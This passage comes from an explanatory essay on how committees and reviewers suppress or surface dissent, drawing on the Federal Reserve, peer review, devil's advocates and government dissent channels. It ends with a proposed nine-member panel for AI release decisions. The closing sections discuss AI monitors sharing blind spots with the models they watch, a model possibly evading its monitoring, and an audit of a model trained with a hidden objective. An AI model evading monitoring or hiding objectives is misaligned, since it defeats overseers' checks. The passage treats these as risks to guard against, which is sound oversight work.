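Newcomers could look influential on this measure because they had conformed, if they started repeating Greenspan's topics in the policy discussion and he returned to those topics at the next meeting. A second measure is less prone to this problem because it compares what members said about the economy with what their colleagues said afterwards in the same meeting's policy discussion. On that measure, newcomers' influence on the committee rose by 2% to 7%, but there was little sign that their influence on Greenspan grew.

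Gardner and Woolley found no lasting harm from publicity. They counted sentences containing words that people use when they reason, in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. The share of such sentences was 14.3% before publication began and 18.6% after, but most of the rise came when Greenspan took over as chair in 1987. After they controlled for who was chair, publishing the transcripts made no significant difference. However, their method doesn't distinguish live argument from prepared speeches, so a member who reads out good reasons and then stops listening scores as well as one who changes a colleague's mind.

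### Whether publicity improved the decisions

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to measure how publicity affected the quality of members' recommendations. In their model, the economy needs either higher or lower interest rates, and each member has private evidence about which. Members also have leanings, such as a greater fear of inflation or of unemployment, and want outsiders to think they are experts. Outsiders could see individual recommendations only after 1993, so the researchers infer how much members cared about their reputations from how their behaviour changed. They then use the model to estimate what members would have recommended if they hadn't cared.

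Publishing the transcripts made correct recommendations more likely overall, though it helped in recessions and did harm in booms. Members mainly toned down their own leanings to recommend what an unbiased expert would. After publication, concern for reputation made governors conform more to the chairman and regional presidents conform less.

However, the model has no outside record of what the economy needed. It estimates this from staff forecasts and the members' own recommendations, and assumes that their remaining errors are independent. If the whole committee and its staff made the same mistake, the model would tend to treat the mistake as correct. Its results may be a fair guide to how publicity affects individual errors, but they can't show whether publicity makes shared blind spots more or less likely.

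The Bank of England tried to keep the benefits of publicity without the harm. Its rate-setters debate freely on one day and read prepared statements on another. The bank publishes transcripts of only the statements, eight years later. Hansen and colleagues favor this arrangement because members have done their thinking before they read a statement, so publicity can encourage preparation without discouraging questions.

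### What a dissenting vote costs

FOMC members were voting for decisions they disagreed with long before 1993, so fear of publicity can't be the main reason they do it. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (*How Monetary Policy Is Made*, 2023) read the records of 268 meetings from 1966 to 1990 and noted the rate each member wanted. About 18% of members wanted a rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the committee's decision, but only 8% of votes were dissents. A member who wanted a rate a point away was only about six percentage points more likely to vote against the decision than one who agreed with it.

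The decision nearly always matched the chair's wishes. For each point the chair wanted to move the rate, the committee moved it by more than 0.8 points. The figure for other governors was about half as large, and for regional presidents it was lower still. Howes and colleagues see this as a sign of the chair's unique power. Laurence Meyer, a governor under Greenspan, similarly wrote that unless you could sway the chairman, "your view was not going to prevail".

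But a chair who listens to everyone and proposes what most members will accept would produce the same numbers. Iaryczower and colleagues note that the chair's proposal generally reflected the majority view in the discussion. So the close match between the chair's wishes and the outcome doesn't show how many members changed their minds, or what they said, to please him.

Better evidence that dissent harms members comes from their later influence. For each vote a member had cast against the committee in the previous four meetings, their effect on the next decision was almost 20% smaller. Howes and colleagues interpret this as a punishment that helps to keep dissent rare. But they also suggest that members may vote against a decision only when they have already lost the argument and expect to keep losing it, in which case lost influence would lead to dissent. Their data can't show which explanation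 is right.

A celebrated chair's prestige probably doesn't explain members' silence. Members were almost 12 percentage points more likely to dissent under William Miller, who lasted only 17 months, than under William McChesney Martin in the 1960s, and about five points more likely to under Paul Volcker and Greenspan. But when Howes and colleagues allowed for differences between individual members, dissent was about 10 points more likely under Miller, Volcker and Greenspan alike than under Martin and Arthur Burns.

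Junior regional Fed presidents may have held back for more practical reasons. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a "young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more moderately.

### Who speaks first

If a chair's opening statement discourages disagreement, any other member's might too. Laboratory studies from the 1980s found that the first solution proposed predicted a group's decision better than its members' earlier private opinions did. But participants chose when to speak, so the first speakers may simply have been the most forceful.

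In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) removed this problem with an experiment at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. ICML reviewers submit their own reviews and then discuss the paper online. For 1,544 papers on which reviewers disagreed, the organisers randomly chose either the most favourable or the least favourable reviewer, asked them to start the discussion, and later asked the other to join in. The participants did not know about the experiment.

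Just over half of the discussions began with the person the organisers had asked. Opening reviewers' original scores averaged 4.0 out of 6 in the favourable group and 2.8 in the unfavourable group. If groups follow whoever speaks first, papers with a favourable opener should have been accepted more often. The conference accepted 21% of them, compared with 25% of papers with an unfavourable opener, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, a favourable opener could have raised the acceptance rate by at most about one percentage point.

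The reviewers did influence one another. Their scores moved about a fifth closer together, but toward the average of the original reviews and not toward the view of the reviewer who opened the discussion. Closer agreement does not necessarily mean more accurate scores. Stelmakh and colleagues mention a study of doctors' care in which paired reviewers agreed more with their partners after discussion, but no more with other pairs who had reviewed the same care.

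Unlike governors at an FOMC meeting, the reviewers in this trial had written down their independent impressions before anyone spoke, and the person who opened the discussion had no power over them. Meyer recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain his views and which way he was leaning, so the governors had heard his opinion before the discussion began. Greenspan could also decide what the committee voted on. The trial suggests that speaking first gives a person little influence by itself, at least over people who have already put their views in writing.

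Giving someone the title of leader may not matter much. Alan Blinder and the economist John Morgan had students act as central bankers, alone and in groups. In a version of the experiment published in 2008, groups did better than individuals, but groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one. We can learn little from this about celebrated leaders, because the students had no reason to think theirs was a genius.

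### The dissents of 2025 and 2026

Open dissent on the FOMC became much more common in 2025. At all five meetings from July 2025 to January 2026, at least one member voted against the decision:

| Meeting | Decision | Wanted a lower rate | Wanted a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | No change | Waller, Bowman | |
| September 2025 | Quarter-point cut | Miran | |
| October 2025 | Quarter-point cut | Miran | Schmid |
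| December 2025 | Quarter-point cut | Miran | Schmid, Goolsbee |
| January 2026 | No change | Miran, Waller | |

Ten of the 59 votes (17%) were dissents, more than twice the rate between 1970 and 2008. The July meeting was the first since 1993 at which two governors dissented together.

All seven votes for lower rates came from governors Donald Trump had appointed, while he was publicly demanding lower rates. Stephen Miran was on leave from his job as the president's chief economic adviser, and Christopher Waller was a candidate to succeed Powell as chairman. Concern for reputation usually predicts conformity, but it predicts dissent if the person who decides a member's next job dislikes the majority's view. Iaryczower and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. Regional presidents' disagreement with the chair tracked unemployment in their own districts only after they knew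 the public would read their words.

The political explanation doesn't show that the dissenters were wrong. Waller argued in July that the job market was weakening. Two days after the vote, the government lowered its estimate of job growth in May and June by 258,000, and the committee cut rates at its next meeting. Michelle Bowman's votes can also be read as either partisan or consistent. She voted against a half-point cut in September 2024, under President Biden, and against leaving rates unchanged under Trump, but she wanted a quarter-point cut both times.

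The three votes for a higher rate are harder to attribute to ambition, because Jeffrey Schmid and Austan Goolsbee are regional Fed presidents and voted against the White House's wishes. Goolsbee wanted to wait for more inflation figures, which a government shutdown had delayed.

Howes and colleagues predict more dissent when a chair is about to leave, since he has less time to punish it. Powell's term as chairman was due to end in May 2026, so the votes fit this prediction. But it appears in a version of their paper dated December 2025, after most of these dissents, so the votes are only a weak test of it.

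More dissent would improve scrutiny most if it raised dangers the majority had overlooked, but FOMC votes rarely do that. Howes and colleagues found that members disagreed mostly because they had different beliefs about how much a change in interest rates would affect prices and output. A committee can argue about that at every meeting and still share a blind spot about the banks. In 2006 Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, voted against the committee four times in a row because he wanted higher rates to control inflation. His votes did not draw attention to subprime mortgages.

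## Devil's advocates, dissent channels and second reviewers

Lacker voted against his colleagues over inflation, a subject they were already arguing about. When nobody on a committee doubts an assumption, the committee can still appoint someone to argue against it. For centuries, the Catholic Church assigned an official, nicknamed the devil's advocate, to argue against each proposed saint.

### Appointing someone to disagree

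Having one objector is meant to make it easier for others to object. In Asch's conformity experiments, people went along with the group's wrong answer far less often if one other person gave the right one. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth went further in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, saying that even a challenger who is wrong frees other people to say what they think.

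Nemeth doubts that an appointed challenger is as effective as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant decided how much compensation to award in a legal case. Participants read arguments that seemed to come from three other people but were written by the experimenters. Two of the three shared the participant's preference for a low award. The third also agreed, sincerely wanted a high award, or argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments. When participants later listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of reasons for the view they already held.

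Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers followed this up in 2001 in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, which measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. The sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of the three. Dissent therefore seems to stimulate thinking less well when it is assigned, even if the advocate believes it.

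Groups with an appointed critic did better in studies that compared them with groups that had none. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and concluded that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the "expert approach", in which a group receives one expert's recommendation and nobody criticises it. A panel that relies on a celebrated authority is in a similar position. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research also favoured dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a complete rival plan on opposite assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two methods in 25 groups and found that those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to make a plan.

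The two lines of research are compatible. An appointed critic is better than none, and a sincere one is better still, but a chair can't make someone disagree sincerely. All of these studies were laboratory exercises, and Nemeth's measured people's thoughts and proposed solutions, not the outcomes of real decisions.

A warning from an appointed critic carries less information than one from a sincere analyst. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of happening. The analyst warns 60% of the time when an attack is coming and 10% of the time when it isn't, so her warning raises the chance to 24%. A critic whose job is to argue that an attack is coming will do so whether or not one is, so her warning alone leaves the chance at 5%. Her listeners have to judge her reasons, which takes more effort than noticing that an analyst is worried.

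The best-known standing devil's advocate is a small unit in Israeli military intelligence that argues against the service's own assessments. It was set up after the Agranat Commission investigated how Egypt and Syria had taken Israel by surprise in 1973. Its name, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, citing Israel's Channel 12, the unit's head warned four times in the three weeks before 7 October 2023 that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. Two of the warnings were letters to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government.

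The devil's advocate unit did its job, and its warnings reached the right people. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* attributes the failure partly to senior officials' faith in the prevailing view of Hamas, and partly to neglect of the unit, which had shrunk to a handful of staff. How much weight the warnings deserved depends on how often the unit had warned of wars that never came. Sincere dissent didn't help either. *The New York Times* reported that in July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched a captured plan for a mass attack, and that a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

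In both cases the officials were free to read the warning and do nothing. A rule requiring them to say which evidence they reject and what would change their minds addresses that failure more directly than a better critic would.

### Protected channels

*Stifling Dissent*, a report by the Washington watchdog Project On Government Oversight, reviews six US agencies' official channels for disagreement. Some channels only pass a complaint upwards, while others must resolve it. Many employees called the channels a waste of time and said they feared retaliation, though some who had used them reported none. The report found few public examples of a channel changing a policy.

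The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has one of the more formal systems for handling dissent. An employee who disagrees with a draft can refuse to concur. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* gives the example of a report on the Oconee plant in South Carolina, which ten inspectors and supervisors had to sign. The signature page would have listed anyone who still disagreed with the draft as not concurring, and the agency would have owed that person a formal written response. Once the agency has taken a position, an employee can challenge it by filing a "differing professional opinion".

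The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Differing Views Program makes it harder for reviewers to stay silent, because they have to put their names to the result, but staff rarely use it. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency makes thousands of decisions a year and that staff invoke the process about ten times or fewer. Colleagues may settle most disagreements informally, as the agency encourages, or few people may think a formal objection is worth the trouble.

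Delay is one reason a dissent channel might not be effective. In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a differing opinion arguing that the reactors should not run until their owner showed that they could withstand earthquakes on newly discovered faults. The agency took more than a year to reject it, and the plant kept running in the meantime.

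In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for deciding differing professional opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. For refusals to concur, which had been taking 59 business days, the new target is 11 to 15. Staff assigned to a case now work only on that case until they finish it. They first check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue. A screening tool ranks each case by safety importance, which determines how much effort it gets. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days.

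Political pressure contributed to this. The ADVANCE Act directed the NRC to keep the effects of dissent on its schedules in proportion to safety, and a 2025 executive order required faster licensing. But politicians weren't the only ones to complain about the old system. The NRC had started its own project to improve the process in March 2018 (Harrison, 2018, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*). Former commissioners, managers and staff discussed further improvements at a June 2025 workshop held by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025).

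An answer in three weeks can still affect a decision, but after a year it is usually too late. The screening is more worrying because it ranks each objection by what the agency currently believes about safety, and in a shared blind spot that belief is wrong. Boeing had rated a failure of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, below its most serious category, so an objection about MCAS in 2016 might have scored too low to get much attention. The NRC could reduce this risk with little extra work by having someone outside the disputed office rank the objections, and by fully investigating a few low-ranked ones chosen at random.

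The State Department's Dissent Channel, which lets American diplomats send criticism of policy to the top of the department, began in April 1972. The Secretary of State's Policy Planning Staff handles the messages. According to *The Foreign Service Journal* (2023), the chairperson of the Open Forum, a staff discussion group, objected when the channel began that the procedures did not oblige the department to act on a dissent. Under the 1998 text of the department's *Foreign Affairs Manual*, anyone who retaliated against a user of the channel, or leaked a user's identity, faced disciplinary action.

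Outsiders can't easily judge the channel's record because its messages are confidential. The Foreign Service Journal credits recent messages with prompting new policies, but those messages remain classified. In one message whose contents leaked, 23 diplomats in Kabul warned in July 2021 that Afghanistan's government could collapse soon after American troops left. It collapsed a month later, and the evacuation was chaotic.

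In 2025 a group of officials used the channel to argue against dismantling the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The administration closed the agency anyway. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits their message with prompting inquiries in Congress. One of the group said in the journal that the Secretary of State had publicly denied the message existed. Another was proud of having signed it, "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been".

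The Dissent Channel's formal protections have changed less than the conditions around them. In January 2026 the State Department's rules still exempted messages in the channel from the review that applies to public statements. The department has marked its manual's sections on the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum, dated April 2025, as under review. *Trust is Gone* (2026), by the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, reports a survey of its members from August and September 2026. Some of the 1,061 who responded said that reports from the field now had to match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. The union is a strong critic of the administration, and unhappy members may have been more likely to respond, so the survey is evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

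### The letters of 2025

On 30 June 2025, staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a "Declaration of Dissent" addressed to its administrator, Lee Zeldin. They accused the agency's leaders of abandoning public health and politicising science. Three days later the agency put about 140 of the signers on leave.

The EPA's own ethics office had seen nothing wrong with the dissent. Bogardus (2026), in *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no 'concern'*, quotes emails from the first days of July in which the head of the office wrote that the signers were exercising their right to free speech. The agency still charged them with "conduct unbecoming" a federal employee. A spokeswoman said it had zero tolerance for career staff who unlawfully undermined the administration's agenda.

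Counts of the punishments differ. In September 2025 the employees' union told Bloomberg Government that the EPA had suspended about 100 people without pay for two weeks (*EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent*, 2025). By March 2026 the union's tally was nine staff removed for misconduct, six probationary staff dismissed and more than 50 suspensions served. That June, Senator Van Hollen's office (2026) published a letter from 22 senators that listed 20 people fired and the rest of the 140 suspended. Seven of those fired have brought two lawsuits, MPR News (2026) reported in July.

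Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published a similar letter in August 2025, warning that budget cuts and other decisions risked another disaster like Hurricane Katrina. The agency put 14 of them on leave the next day, according to FireRescue1. It reinstated them in December and put them back on leave a day later. They returned in April 2026 after the agency closed its investigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA Reinstates Staff Who Criticized Trump Cuts to Agency* (2026).

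None of these staff had been in awe of the people they criticised, so the letters don't show whether fame silences people, but they are better evidence about whether fear does. A junior reviewer at another agency has now seen what can happen to people who sign their names. A confidential channel may look safer to her, though after the USAID message it may also look useless. Nobody has yet measured whether staff at these agencies object less often in meetings than they did in 2024.

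### Writing the judgment down first

Sealed estimates avoid much of the copying and the fear of contradicting others, because each person commits to an answer before seeing anyone else's. RAND researchers developed the best-known version, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. Experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own.

Two experiments show why the first, private round matters. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see other people's answers before revising their own. The estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group's average got no more accurate. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola had people share estimates in networks. When everyone had the same number of contacts, sharing made the average more accurate. When everyone could see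 one central person's answer, the group drifted toward it, which helped only if that answer lay toward the truth from the group's average.

Discussion is still useful after reviewers have written down their first judgments. In a "hidden profile" task, each group member knows some facts the others don't, and the best choice becomes clear only when they combine them. Groups often fail because they talk mostly about facts everyone knows. In experiments, groups whose members began with different preferences shared more information and chose better, even when nobody initially preferred the right option. Written first judgments reveal these differences, which a confident opening speaker might otherwise hide.

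The method has drawbacks. People who have committed themselves in writing may defend a bad first guess. Those who guess before hearing an expert's reasons have less information, so a panel should let them revise and keep both estimates. The method can't help if everyone learned the same mistaken theory. Forecasters at the IMF and the Fed could have sealed their estimates in 2005 and still agreed that the banks were safe.

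### What a few dissenters are worth to a reader

Disagreement within a panel helps outsiders only if the panel's report mentions it. The commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* printed separate observations by one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, as an appendix. Feynman had found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

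Summaries often leave out minority views. The classified US intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons recorded that Department of Energy experts doubted that Iraq had bought certain aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The public version stated that most specialists believed the tubes were for enrichment and that some did not. Readers could not tell that the doubters included the government's main experts on centrifuges, the machines that would have used the tubes to enrich uranium.

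The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, had 96 expert contributors to its first full edition in January 2025 and openly described disagreements. For instance, it explained that some experts thought people losing control of AI systems was implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Because it did not report how many held each view, readers can't tell whether the field is evenly split or a few people disagree with everyone else. They also can't tell how many of the experts formed their opinions independently.

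In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén argues that people should often trust a theory more if a few experts reject it than if none do. He defines consensus as a large majority with some real dissent, and unanimity as virtually no dissent. About 97% of the climate papers that take a position on global warming attribute it to human activity, and Dellsén thinks the remaining 3% or so plausibly strengthen the case for human-caused warming.

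His argument depends on how the experts came to agree. Under a hypothesis he calls Groupthink, once a majority forms, virtually all the other experts adopt its view without looking at the evidence. That would produce unanimity, so a unanimous verdict is a reason to suspect Groupthink, and a few dissenters are a reason to doubt it. His example is the French physicist René Blondlot, who claimed in 1903 to have discovered a new radiation called N-rays. Several other French physicists then reported seeing N-rays, presumably because of his standing. An American visitor, Robert Wood, secretly removed a prism from the apparatus in the dark, and Blondlot kept reporting the same observations.

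We can quantify this with the panel of nine reviewers who are each right 70% of the time. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the reader thinks the reviewers are equally likely to have judged independently or to have all repeated a leader who is right 80% of the time.

| Verdict | Chance that the product is safe |
|---|---|
| Nine say safe | 81% |
| Eight say safe, one dangerous | 99.7% |
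| Seven say safe, two dangerous | 98.6% |
| Six say safe, three dangerous | 92.7% |

Even a six-to-three vote is better evidence here than a unanimous one, because dissent shows that the reviewers were not all repeating the leader.

The result depends on the copying being nearly total, as Dellsén's hypothesis requires. If the suspected panel copied the leader only half the time, dissent would be compatible with copying, and the product would be 98% likely to be safe after nine votes out of nine, compared with 96% after eight out of nine. Dellsén accepts that no answer fits every case. He also excludes questions on which experts are very unlikely to be wrong, such as whether the Earth is round.

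Organisations that know readers treat disagreement as a sign of independent judgment could stage it. If a nine-member panel always includes one dissenter for appearance's sake, the dissent gives readers no reason to think that the other eight judged for themselves.

### Second reviewers who fail together

A second reviewer who never hears the first one's verdict can't copy it, but may still make the same mistakes. Engineers had proposed having separate teams write the same critical program, so that a majority vote would override any one team's error. This works very well if the errors are independent, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in 1986.

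Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on the same million inputs. The programs were good, and six never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions should have failed on the same input about 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, with as many as eight versions failing together, because students who had never met made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

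Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained the reason mathematically a year earlier. If some cases are harder than others, the chance that two separate reviewers both miss a flaw is

(average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across cases

Suppose 10% of flaws are hard to spot, and each of two reviewers misses 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 12.5% of all flaws. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 1.6% of flaws. Because they have trouble with the same hard flaws, both miss about 6.6%, roughly four times as many, even though neither has influenced the other.

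Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that two reviewers who use different methods can catch more flaws together than two whose misses are independent. If the second reviewer in the example finds a different tenth of the flaws hard, the two together miss only 1%. It is therefore more useful to choose a second reviewer who easily finds the flaws the first finds hard than to choose one for her general skill.

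Second reviewers are still worth having. In a follow-up study, Knight and Leveson found that sets of three programs deciding by majority failed about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs' errors had been independent, the improvement would have been several hundredfold, so an engineer who assumed independence would have badly underestimated the remaining risk.

AI developers increasingly use models to grade and monitor other models, but different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the most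 accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. Both studies tested models that are now long outdated, though errors were becoming more alike as models improved.

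Suppose a model gets 20 out of 100 questions wrong, and the grader has no answer key. A grader that is also wrong 20% of the time, but whose errors are independent of the model's, would accept one or two of the 20 wrong answers. A grader with the same overall accuracy would accept six if it failed on half of the questions the model got wrong and gave the model's wrong answer in 60% of those cases. When Anthropic had Claude examine 9.2 million transcripts for break-ins by Claude models, the result would not have revealed a blind spot that the examiner shared with those models.

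### A panel of nine

These rules apply the evidence above to a hypothetical nine-member panel, set up by a government or a shared industry fund to judge whether new AI models are safe to release.

| Rule | Failure it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three members start by testing the model, three by reading the developer's training and monitoring records, and three come from other fields, such as accident investigation | All nine finding the same cases hard | Wider access to negotiate, and fewer specialists on each question |
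| Each member seals a numerical estimate, with reasons, before hearing the others or reading the developer's conclusion | Copying the developer or a famous colleague | Extra days, and first estimates made without the developer's arguments |
| Four objections force another round of tests | A majority overriding a minority that has noticed something | Delay for about a quarter of safe models |
| Any single objection gets a written answer within two weeks from someone who didn't write the disputed finding | Officials reading a warning and doing nothing | Staff time spent on weak objections |
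| If all nine agree, two outsiders spend a week building the case against them | An assumption that nobody on the panel questions | A week, for criticism that is weaker than sincere dissent |
| AI graders come from a different developer than the model, and people regrade 300 of the answers on which the graders agree | Models accepting one another's mistakes | About 50 hours of work, at ten minutes an answer |
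| The published report gives all nine first estimates without names, and puts the minority's reasons in the summary | Readers mistaking copied agreement for separate judgments | Readers can't weigh each member's expertise |
| Members serve fixed terms, and the developer has no say in their pay or reappointment | Silence to protect a career | Difficulty removing a poor member |

The panel publishes the estimates but not the discussion, because junior members of the Fed's committee asked fewer questions once they knew outsiders would read the transcripts. Evaluators embedded in the company could supply the records, but they shouldn't sit on the panel that judges their work.

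The threshold of four objections is a compromise. If each member is right 70% of the time, independently, the possible thresholds compare as follows:

| Objections needed for more tests | Safe models delayed | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 27% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% |

If one model in 20 is dangerous, lowering the threshold from five objections to four delays about 44 safe models for each extra dangerous one it catches. That is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than 44 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and a company and a regulator may well disagree about whether it is.

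The sealed estimates are meant to keep members from copying a leader. If members copied an 80% accurate leader half the time, the panel would miss 12% of dangerous models at the four-objection threshold and delay 22% of safe ones, slightly fewer than without copying. Even without copying, real members would do worse than the table suggests, because they would find some of the same flaws hard to see.

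In a hypothetical review, a panel of nine estimates how likely it is that a model could evade its monitoring, and any estimate above 10% counts as an objection. The sealed estimates are 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 20% and 30%, and the two highest come from members who read the monitoring records. If the developer's well-known head of safety had opened the meeting by saying 1%, and everyone had moved halfway toward that, those two members would have said 10.5% and 15.5%, and might have lowered their estimates further.

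Two objections aren't enough to trigger more tests, but both members are owed an answer. Suppose the answer is that the gap they noticed affects only old logs. Two colleagues check the recent logs, find the same gap, and raise their estimates to 15%. The panel now has four objections and orders more tests. If the colleagues had found no gap, the only loss would have been a few extra days of review.

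Testing whether the rules work would require some cases where the truth is known in advance. A developer could occasionally include a model with a deliberately planted flaw among the real ones it hands over. Anthropic researchers did something like this in 2025, when they trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only talk to the model and had no access to its training data or inner workings. Twenty such cases would give the panel a rough idea of how often each member catches a flaw and which members tend to miss the same ones, so it could replace one of them with someone who searches differently. The drawbacks are that members would spend some of their time on planted flaws, and developers would have to make good ones.
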